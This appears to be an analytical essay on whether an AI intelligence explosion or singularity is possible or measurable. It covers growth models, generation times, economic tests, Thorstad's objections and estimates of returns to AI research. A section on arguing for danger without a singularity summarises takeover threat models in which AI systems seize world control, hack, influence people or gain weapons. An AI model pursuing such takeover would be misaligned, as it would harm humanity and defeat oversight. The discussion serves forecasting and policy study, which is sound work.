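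For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* the total is infinite, so capability is finite on every date. It still eventually overtakes every exponential curve, because it is squared in each equal stretch of time, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. A rule like this could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the research population grew. Kurzweil preferred it to the steeper rules because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, so even he did not expect a literal singularity. But a small change to the rule can bring the singularity back, as happened when Moravec squared the logarithmic factor in a similar equation.

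The opposite mismatch occurs if capability *A* starts at zero and grows at a rate of e^*A*. This growth has a singularity, but capability has risen only to about 7 when 99.9 per cent of the time before the singularity has passed. Almost all the growth happens in a final instant, too fast for any physical process to follow. A vertical asymptote is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for alarming growth.

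### How long each round takes

These equations assume that every gain feeds back immediately. In practice, AI development happens in loops. People or machines design a better system, train it and use it to work on the next one. The time one loop takes is the *generation time*. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also happens in loops. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Engineers can usually ignore steps that short, but an AI loop may take months or years.

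Suppose that each loop takes a year and adds *A*² to capability *A*. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in five years. This growth eventually outgrows any exponential, but there is no singularity, because a finite number of finite steps never adds up to infinity. The continuous equation with the same returns reaches infinity after one year, when yearly loops have only raised capability to 2.

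Ord turns this into a theorem. Growth that proceeds in loops has a singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The loop times add up to a finite total. He calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- Capability passes every finite level if the loops continue for ever. This is the *boundlessness condition*.

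If the loop times have no finite total, only finitely many loops can finish before any given date. If capability has a ceiling, no number of loops can raise it past that ceiling. When the loop times have a finite total and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many loops finish by a finite date, and capability passes any given level before that date.

The loops must shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Loops of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Loops of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they allow no singularity however much each one achieves. Chalmers's case of gains that halve each time fails the other condition however short the loops are, because the gains add up to a finite total.

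Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing the other, and this has odd results. In Ord's example, the *n*th loop takes, say, 1/*n*^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/*n* to capability. This is a singularity, but capability takes about a century to become infinite, and by the time it has risen by 100 units, a single loop has to take around 10^−36 seconds.

The theorem also shows that doubling times, which forecasters tend to report, are the wrong measure for detecting singular growth. A doubling time, such as the four months in the Apollo Research report, combines the length of a loop with the size of the gain. In the example with yearly loops, the doubling time drops to about five weeks by the fifth year and keeps falling towards zero, even though every loop still takes a year and no singularity is possible.

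In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) modelled a case in which the loops do shorten. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, at a pace proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once machines could do the job, a steady budget would buy more artificial computer scientists every year, and they would cut the cost of the next ones. The equations reached an "infinity point" after about four and a half years if each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, the equivalent of all human computer scientists. With a tenth of that money it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, so spending a hundred times less made the wait less than five times longer. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but he thought that a hundredfold expansion within the 11 years was very likely.

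Ord simplifies the model to the arithmetic of Chalmers's speed explosion, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then half a year and so on, becoming infinite at year 4. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips.

| Time in years | Speed with no minimum loop time | Speed with a three-month minimum |
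|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

From the fourth doubling onwards, every loop takes three months, so speed doubles four times a year and growth is exponential, at sixteenfold a year. The two columns are identical until three months before the supposed singularity, so someone watching the speeds until then could not tell which column the world was in. Sixteenfold growth a year would still be worrying. If the minimum were one second instead of three months, speed would double 26 times before the loops reached it, a gain of about 67-million-fold.

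Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Finding a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades, and finding better training methods takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly start with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate while machines shortened the generation times, and settle into much faster exponential growth before levelling off. Growth might level off well short of the best possible intelligence, for instance because training data ran short or silicon chips reached their limits, so the resulting system might not reason perfectly.

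### The choice of measure

So far we have used *A* for capability without explaining how to measure it. AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by the share a system gets right. François Chollet, who designs such tests, argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. On his view, two systems with the same score could differ greatly in intelligence if one had needed far more data to reach it. Even if researchers agreed on what intelligence is, they would still have to decide how much weight to give each skill.

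Even an agreed ranking of all AI systems would not determine which scale to use for measuring progress. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially on the basic measure. Ord notes that it is unclear which description is better, and general measures of AI progress have the same problem.

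Taking the logarithm of a quantity does not remove a singularity from its growth. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, which makes knowledge the logarithm of speed. While humans add to knowledge at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, both quantities reach infinity on the same date. Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time can look much slower on a logarithmic scale, where it may rise only as the square of time.

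This is a problem for planners because almost nobody expects the property that doesn't depend on the scale to occur, and the acceleration that people do worry about can disappear on a different scale. Statements about order are more robust. If one system outperforms another at a task, or first beats the best human at it in March 2027, stretching the scale doesn't change that.

A singularity doesn't survive every change of measure either. Take a system that gets one task in 100 wrong, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000. The average number of tasks between failures rises tenfold each time, while reliability goes from 99 to 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. If the system stops making mistakes, the first measure goes to infinity and the second simply reaches 100 per cent. Physicists call an infinity of this sort a *coordinate singularity*, because it comes from the way they have chosen to describe the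 system. The best-known example is at the event horizon of a black hole. Karl Schwarzschild's equations of 1916 gave an infinity there, and physicists needed decades to establish that it was an artefact. (The horizon is therefore a poor emblem for a real singularity, though a good one for Vinge's limit on what observers can see.)

The measure most often quoted in debates about AI progress may behave this way. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes in half of its attempts. Ord observes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was completely reliable at the kind of tasks tested, whatever their length. Such a system might still learn slowly or lack originality. There is also little reason to think that a longer horizon by itself shortens the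 next loop.

Computing power raises a similar difficulty. Much recent progress has come from training systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Unlimited computing power might perfect those skills but improve judgement in politics or business far less, because computers can't check the answers there. Effective compute could therefore reach a singularity while machines remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

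### A date of infinity that passed

The 1960 model that predicted an infinite population in 2026 has now run its full course. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster's group supposed that humans, who can communicate and cooperate, grow faster as they become more numerous. Their best fit was:

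population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is very nearly the hyperbolic case, with an exponent *r* of about 2. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he didn't really believe the population would become infinite and was using the prediction to draw attention to overpopulation.

The date passed without incident. The formula gives about 63 billion people for the start of 2024, whereas the United Nations figure for that year was 8.2 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*. Yet International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula outperformed most demographers' forecasts during the 1970s and 1980s. The real population fell behind it only from about 1993. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in Science called "World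 Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

By then the acceleration behind the curve had already stopped. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.9 per cent in 1993. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the rate peaked in the early 1960s. (The same article calls the curve exponential, but an exponential curve doesn't reach infinity on any date.) Someone who checked only the total population would have kept trusting the formula for about thirty years after the acceleration stopped, but would have found the problem much sooner by checking the growth rate or how many children people were having.

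The data never fixed the date very firmly either. Von Foerster's group put the uncertainty at about five and a half years, but that figure assumes the form of the curve and the data are correct. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a slightly larger exponent, which moves the singularity back more than seventy years to around 2100, also fits reasonably well.

The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks the mathematics validly described faster-than-exponential growth, and that the mistake was to treat a temporary pattern as a universal law. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes the pattern as a feedback loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The loop broke when richer societies stopped turning their wealth into larger families. Alexander suggests that AI might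 repair it by turning money into researchers directly. The failure of the 1960 formula doesn't rule that out, because the formula concerned human births. But it is a reason not to trust any AI forecast that fits past data well but doesn't explain what keeps the loop going.

### Tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked how a singularity would affect national accounts. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; revised journal version 2021), he counts it as having occurred when economic growth exceeds 20 per cent a year.

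His argument depends on how easily businesses can replace labour with computers and software, which he calls information capital. If the two are poor substitutes, cheap computing soon stops mattering because the economy is limited by what computing can't do. If they are good substitutes, businesses keep shifting towards information capital as its price rapidly falls. Eventually information capital produces nearly everything, including more information capital, and growth speeds up. In his simulation, the labour force stays constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive every year, and labour and capital are fairly good substitutes. Growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages also soar, although workers' share of income keeps shrinking.

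The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The growth *rate* in Nordhaus's equation rises exponentially, so output grows much as it does under the *A* log *A* rule. Because output is finite on every date, his economic singularity is not a literal singularity.

He proposed six tests of whether such a transition was under way and applied them to American data. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated his tests, keeping three, dropping the other three and adding new ones.

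| Sign | Nordhaus's result, 2017 version | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about 2100 before it reaches the critical level | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped because the direction is unclear |
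| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss fast productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The tracker has 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. Six are neutral, four show mild evidence of transformation and two show strong evidence. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

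An indicator can earn the top grade, "strong evidence," just by rising at its old pace, because the lab compares it with a forecast that holds its trend flat after 2010. The notes on both indicators with that grade describe them as continuing their historical upward trend, and neither entry indicates that the trend has sped up.

Productivity is the more direct test, but reports for 2025 conflict. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, relays a claim that American productivity growth doubled that year. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates it at about 1.9 per cent, just below the long-run average. Growth can double from a poor year without becoming exceptional, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break from recent levels.

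These results are fair evidence that an economic singularity had not begun by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin. Nordhaus gets his dates by extending present trends in a straight line, even though he is testing the hypothesis that those trends will bend. A commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* objects that the method uses a fairly small amount of short-term data and a highly opinionated model. The disagreement over the fourth sign supports the objection to the model. Nordhaus expects capital, adjusted for quality, to rise relative to output as the singularity approaches, while the Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects each unit of capital eventually to produce more and the ratio to fall. A government tracking this ratio would therefore not know whether to treat a rise or a fall as the warning sign.

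Nordhaus points out that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when a drone flies with none, even if the number of flights stays the same. This is another coordinate singularity, because the infinity comes from how productivity is measured.

### What a planner can use

Planners can't use the literal sense of "singularity" to set a deadline, since a small change in the fitted curve can move the date by decades. They can't use it as a warning sign either, because whether growth is singular depends on what happens at every later level of capability. No measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. Suppose a company's systems improve by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the monthly improvement kept rising by 10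 percentage points, capability would grow about 310-fold over the year, but the curve would never reach a vertical asymptote, though an official might take the first three months for the start of a singularity.

For the same reason, learning that a singularity is impossible would not be a good reason to relax. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and then never accelerates it again. The progress curve would keep its shape, with no explosion, but society would have to absorb what used to be a decade of AI progress every year.

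The mathematics is most useful for identifying generation time as a quantity to track. It is measured in days or months, so people can record it without first agreeing on a scale of intelligence. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their loops take, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it practises on problems with checkable answers. A steady fall in those times would be evidence that the loop was speeding up, and a regulator could ask how much further they could fall.

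A legal minimum on the length of each loop would rule out a literal singularity, but it wouldn't keep progress slow. With four loops a year, capability grows sixteenfold annually if each loop doubles it, and ten-thousandfold if each loop multiplies it by ten. The rule would also need to limit the gain per loop, so the regulator would still have to choose a measure of capability. The regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by listing specific abilities that a new system may not have until inspectors have examined the previous one.

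## Is a singularity likely enough to plan around?

Thorstad thinks the singularity will probably never happen. If he is right, a regulator could define an intelligence explosion precisely, measure the right things, and still spend years preparing for an event that never comes. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human levels of general intelligence. He objects to the claim that self-improving machines would gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such growth is improbable to begin with, and that its defenders haven't produced enough evidence to overcome that improbability.

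### Five reasons for doubt

The first reason is the burden of proof. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, and says that such a claim needs strong evidence. Showing that very fast growth is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out, isn't enough.

A singularity is improbable largely because the growth has to last so long. In the comments on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post that condenses the paper, one reader asked why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough. A reply compared growth that soon stops to the rise in world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. A rough calculation supports Thorstad. At 10 per cent growth per generation, machines would need 73 generations to become a thousand times more intelligent. If each generation had an independent 95 per cent chance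 of sustaining that rate, the chance that all 73 would do so is about 2 per cent.

Another commenter replied that very fast growth may not be extraordinary, because economists such as David Roodman have found that world output grew hyperbolically over the very long run. On this view, the singularity would continue an old pattern. But population growth was part of that pattern and stopped accelerating in the 1960s, so anyone who defends this view has to explain why AI would restart the pattern.

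Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator. In the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. His most relevant example is the computer chip. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put vastly more people and money into semiconductor research as its productivity fell eighteen-fold. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking.

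The chip figure is less damaging than it looks if machines do the research. Chips went through 21 or 22 doublings in that period, so an eighteen-fold rise in effort means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Unlike the number of human researchers, the number of AI researchers might double whenever computing power does, because twice the computing power can run twice as many copies. The next doubling would then need 1.14 times the work but have twice the workforce, so it would take 57 per cent as long, and the one after that would be shorter again. The commenter who mentioned Roodman made the general point that progress can accelerate even though every doubling is harder than the last, as long as research output grows faster than the difficulty. However, the calculation assumes that only the workforce matters and that new chips are available as soon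 as they are designed.

The third reason, bottlenecks, casts doubt on that assumption. If an algorithm spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the other steps improve. Better hardware similarly requires mines, factories, equipment and electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software may have bottlenecks too, since people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, and these may be close to their best possible performance.

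Recent progress in software is evidence against his view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Neural networks were evidently far from their limit in 2019, although that doesn't show how far they are from it now. The general argument also only sets a ceiling on the speedup. If the step that can't be sped up takes a tenth of the time, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, and if it takes a hundredth, at most a hundred times faster. Either ceiling might rule out a singularity and still allow faster change than a government could cope with.

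His fourth reason is physical limits. As engineers pack more transistors into a chip, it needs more energy and becomes harder to keep cool. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. These limits are a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion that depends on better chips, but less of one if the explosion comes from better software running on chips a company already owns.

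The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent over those fifty years, and anyone who believes they did would have to explain what "intelligent" means. If intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, even exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

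Part of this depends on the choice of scale. Linear growth on the Elo scale used for chess and Go is exponential growth in the odds of winning. That point doesn't obviously apply to weather forecasts, which nobody scores by the odds of beating another forecaster. Thorstad also invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon has, but it may reflect only reliability, so it doesn't fully meet his challenge.

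### Turing and Moore's law

Thorstad then examines whether two leading defenders of the singularity have met the burden of proof. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing what Turing designed with what an average person designs. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas. Sceptics can agree that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could talk about design ability instead of intelligence, but then he would need Turing's machines to be good designers, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything.

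Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He proposes that

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort and recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose that the AI does the design work and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. The shape of the growth then depends entirely on how recalcitrance changes as *I* rises.

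| Recalcitrance | Speed of growth is proportional to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | *I*² | Hyperbolic growth, infinite at a finite date |
| Stays constant | *I* | Exponential growth |
| Rises as √*I* | √*I* | Quadratic growth |
| Rises as *I* | A constant | A straight line |

Bostrom uses the first row. In his model, intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. His figures fit a version in which human designers work at a steady rate while the AI adds effort that starts equal to theirs and grows with its intelligence. Without the AI's contribution, intelligence would have doubled once in those 18 months.

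The argument therefore depends on the claim that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Bostrom supports it by supposing that a system's capability doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says roughly matches Moore's law combined with advances in software. Thorstad answers that effort was not constant, since the research behind each doubling grew eighteen-fold, and that intelligence did not double whenever transistor counts did. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case the model doesn't produce even exponential growth.

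Only the second of these criticisms is serious. The eighteen-fold figure measures the effort behind each *doubling*, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort behind each *unit*. The number of transistors per chip grew roughly three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort behind each additional transistor fell enormously. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, growth would be proportional to about *I*^1.8 instead of *I*², and intelligence would still reach infinity at a finite date. Recalcitrance rises only if intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware, so Thorstad's case against Bostrom depends on his fifth reason, which is also the one most sensitive to how people measure intelligence.

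Bostrom gives further reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad is more persuasive about these. Engineers could make rapid improvements to the first brain emulation, train an AI on the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. These gains are plausible, but that doesn't show they would continue through several orders of magnitude. Thorstad remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and its benefits have been limited. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight about software might produce superintelligence in one step. Thorstad thinks this restates the hope behind the singularity hypothesis without giving evidence that such an insight exists.

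### Arguing for danger without a singularity

If Thorstad is right, one well-known argument for existential risk loses an important premise. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a system that became superintelligent in days or months would outpace everyone else and take control of the world. Other writers, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argue for catastrophic risk without assuming an explosion. Thorstad commends them for this but says they face three hurdles that the original argument avoided.

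The first hurdle is to explain how AI systems would come to dominate the world. Slower progress gives rival projects time to compete for power, and gives people time to learn about the machines and react. That makes a takeover by a single system hard to explain. The hurdle is lower for Kulveit and colleagues, who describe many systems gradually replacing people without any of them ruling the world.

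The second hurdle is to explain how less powerful systems could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In place of Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers", Carlsmith lists more ordinary abilities such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad replies that a rogue system could cause a financial crash or misfire some missiles without coming close to causing an existential catastrophe. He notes a growing consensus that even someone who fired every nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of causing one. This is a good reason to demand detail from people who predict extinction. But most governments would also want to prevent disasters that humanity could recover from, so the subject would still deserve attention without a convincing explanation of how extinction could happen.

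The third is to explain why people should act now if the danger is distant. Safety techniques for earlier rule-based expert systems might be useless for today's neural networks, and today's techniques could go out of date too. Later generations will know more about the problem and may be richer, with fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. But a transition without an explosion need not be distant. MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century requires no explosion, and they think it could begin once AI systems collectively match human researchers.

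### A weaker hypothesis

Several philosophers have responded to sceptics by defending a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, examines how far recent criticism undermines the argument for a singularity. It concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change the capabilities of AI models quickly and in ways that matter for safety.

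In *Rebooting the singularity*, written partly in response to Thorstad, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought's Tom Davidson separate the two claims more formally into a strong and a weak version of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, that the arguments for it are much more forceful, and that the objections to it are less convincing. They also defend the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model. Their abstract concludes that both versions still demand serious attention. The subtitle of Kirk-Giannini's lecture in Syracuse University's *Rebooting the Singularity* (2026) was bolder: "why you should still expect AI progress to be fast and furious". A planner can start work because the hypothesis deserves serious attention, without expecting progress to be that fast.

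The weaker claim is harder to attack because fewer things have to go right. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, a thirtyfold gain takes 36 generations, instead of the 73 needed for the stronger claim. Bottlenecks, falling returns and physical limits all make sustained growth less likely, but they don't rule out a short burst near the start, while easy improvements remain. Thorstad himself says that falling research productivity may pose no severe threat to research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If AI systems became thirty times as capable in a year and bottlenecks then ended the acceleration, he would be right that no singularity had occurred, but inspectors, courts and safety researchers would have had a year to adjust to the change.

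Defenders of the singularity who make this retreat give up what made the idea distinctive. A thirtyfold gain might not be enough for one company's system to take over the world, so people who warn about such a gain couldn't rely on Bostrom's conclusion and would have to clear at least the first two of Thorstad's hurdles.

### The returns to AI research

Whether even a short burst is likely depends mainly on the returns to research effort, *r*. As Chan and colleagues use the term, *r* is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does the research and *r* is above 1, each round of progress produces more than enough extra labour for the next round.

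GPT-2 shows why *r* is hard to estimate. A 700-fold improvement in seven years is about nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months. If the research effort behind it grew a hundredfold, which is 6.6 doublings, then *r* is about 1.4 and an automated company's progress would accelerate. If effort grew ten-thousandfold, *r* is about 0.7 and it wouldn't. Estimating *r* therefore requires knowing how much research went in, and much of that information belongs to private companies.

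For this reason, researchers have also looked at older kinds of software with a longer public record. *Rebooting the singularity* uses estimates by Erdil and colleagues, including one for linear programming, a standard method for problems such as scheduling flights. When Kirk-Giannini posted a draft for comment, a reader noticed that it gave *r* as 1.51 for linear programming, whereas the original table seemed to give 1.077. The reader also found a misplaced decimal point in the lower bound of a 90 per cent confidence interval, which should have been 0.82 to 2.42. Kirk-Giannini agreed that the draft contained errors and said he had meant to use the results of a simpler calculation, which he trusted more because they depended less on the choice of model.

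The width of the interval matters more than the corrections, because progress fades without more outside effort at 0.82 but accelerates strongly at 2.42. Forethought's rough estimate of a 50 per cent chance that software progress would accelerate is about as definite as an estimate from such figures can be.

Commenters also questioned the model's default assumption that doubling effective compute doubles the research workforce. One reader objected that two copies of the same AI are not like two people with different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini asked him to imagine a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. The copies would start out identical but could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that hired people would have to settle for less and less able ones as it grew. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but said that a whole company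 of Avas would share all her blind spots and that progress in science often comes from disagreement.

The result depends heavily on how much research labour additional computing provides. If research labour is proportional to computing raised to the power γ, then doubling computing doubles labour when γ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 when γ = ½. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1/γ. When γ = ½, that threshold is 2, and most of the interval from 0.82 to 2.42 is below it. Companies could estimate γ cheaply by giving the same research problems to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of one system and comparing the results.

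Models of this kind hold the intelligence of AI systems fixed, although the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. This omission favours the defenders, and Ord suggests that the models may therefore give a lower bound on what could happen. That holds only if the models are right about everything else, including the supply of experiments.

### Measuring the loop

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors approach the question through the AI systems that companies use now. They avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" because people use it inconsistently. A company that used it only for full automation could report no recursive self-improvement as long as one human remained on the research team. They ask instead whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the computing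 power for training and all other outside inputs stopped growing.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms affect how easy the next improvement is to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find improvements faster. Economists measure such links by elasticities, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. The strength of the second loop is the product of its two elasticities, and the acceleration sustains itself if

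(algorithms → pace of improvement) + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → pace of improvement) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that the first elasticity is 0.4, the second 0.8 and the third 0.9. The sum is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.12, and progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips for experiments lowers the third elasticity to 0.5, the sum is 0.8 and progress slows. Thorstad's second reason, in mathematical form, is that the first term alone is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, but AI might add the second term.

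The model also separates automation from acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research *automatable* once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. A company's progress could still slow after that point because ideas were getting harder to find or experiments had become the bottleneck. The sum could also exceed 1 while people still did part of the work.

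They estimate where the loop stands using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 per cent a point since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Over ten points, a gain of 9 per cent a point multiplies research productivity by 2.4, compared with about four at 15 per cent. On these figures, a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026.

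The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and stresses the uncertainty in both the data and the model. The 9 per cent figure may be too high, because speeding up engineers may not speed up research by as much. An engineer who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. But the paper also reports ample evidence that the figure has been increasing lately, so an average over the whole period may understate the current one. It therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

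Even with a result below the threshold, AI capabilities can rise very fast, and even accelerate. The test holds computing power fixed, but companies keep buying more of it, which can drive progress that the loop is too weak to produce alone. The result does suggest that outsiders can still influence the pace, because progress would eventually slow if the supply of chips, electricity or money stopped growing.

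Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could weaken the loop as AI takes over more research. AI might help with some parts of the work but lack the judgement to choose good problems, in which case human labour would become the limit. Computing power could run short, since experiments, training runs and the AI systems doing the research all need it. Good training data could also run out. Whether any of these stops the loop depends on how well one input can replace another. If cleverer AI systems can learn as much from ten experiments as weaker ones learn from a hundred, a shortage of chips matters much less.

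Klainerman expects the loop to fail at judgement. Current systems improve at objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. He asks what objective would have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, and expects that people will still have to make the AI improvements that need new ideas for the foreseeable future. He also compares self-sustaining AI to synthetic life. Chemists can make many of a cell's components, but after seventy years they still can't assemble them into something that sustains itself. He accepts that some AI systems modify parts of themselves. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks.

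The comparison with life sets a higher standard than the danger requires. A synthetic cell has to survive without chemists, but an AI company has staff who can repair whatever breaks, and progress can accelerate while they are still there. His point about new ideas is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues also say that AI might get better very quickly at particular kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of improvement that AI research needs, which would slow the loop. How much that matters depends on how much of the remaining progress requires a new conceptual framework and how much is careful tuning of existing methods.

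A more common objection is weaker. In July, Altman claimed that the singularity had arrived. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports that experts reject this claim because AI can't yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. That is a fair answer to Altman, but it doesn't rule out a loop in which each model helps engineers build the next, since a model can do that without learning anything after its training.

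A fast loop might also improve only what Cunningham and colleagues call *narrow* capabilities, meaning skill at AI research tasks, rather than the *broad* capabilities that are valuable across the economy. An AI company can generate endless programming practice on its own computers, but it can't do the same for running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. An explosion confined to AI research would affect the outside world much less at first, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

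To reduce the uncertainty, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish three kinds of figures that they think are feasible to share: how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The last comes closest to measuring the loop directly, but someone has to decide which advances count and who gets credit for them. If a company made those judgements about its own research, or used its own AI to make them, outsiders would need a way to check them.

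### Evidence that could settle it

Thorstad's strong hypothesis is almost impossible to confirm in advance. He rejects evidence from a single point on the growth curve because growth might slow later, but any evidence collected before a singularity would come from the early part of the curve. His standard is reasonable for deciding what to believe, but a government that used it to decide when to act would wait until the singularity was over.

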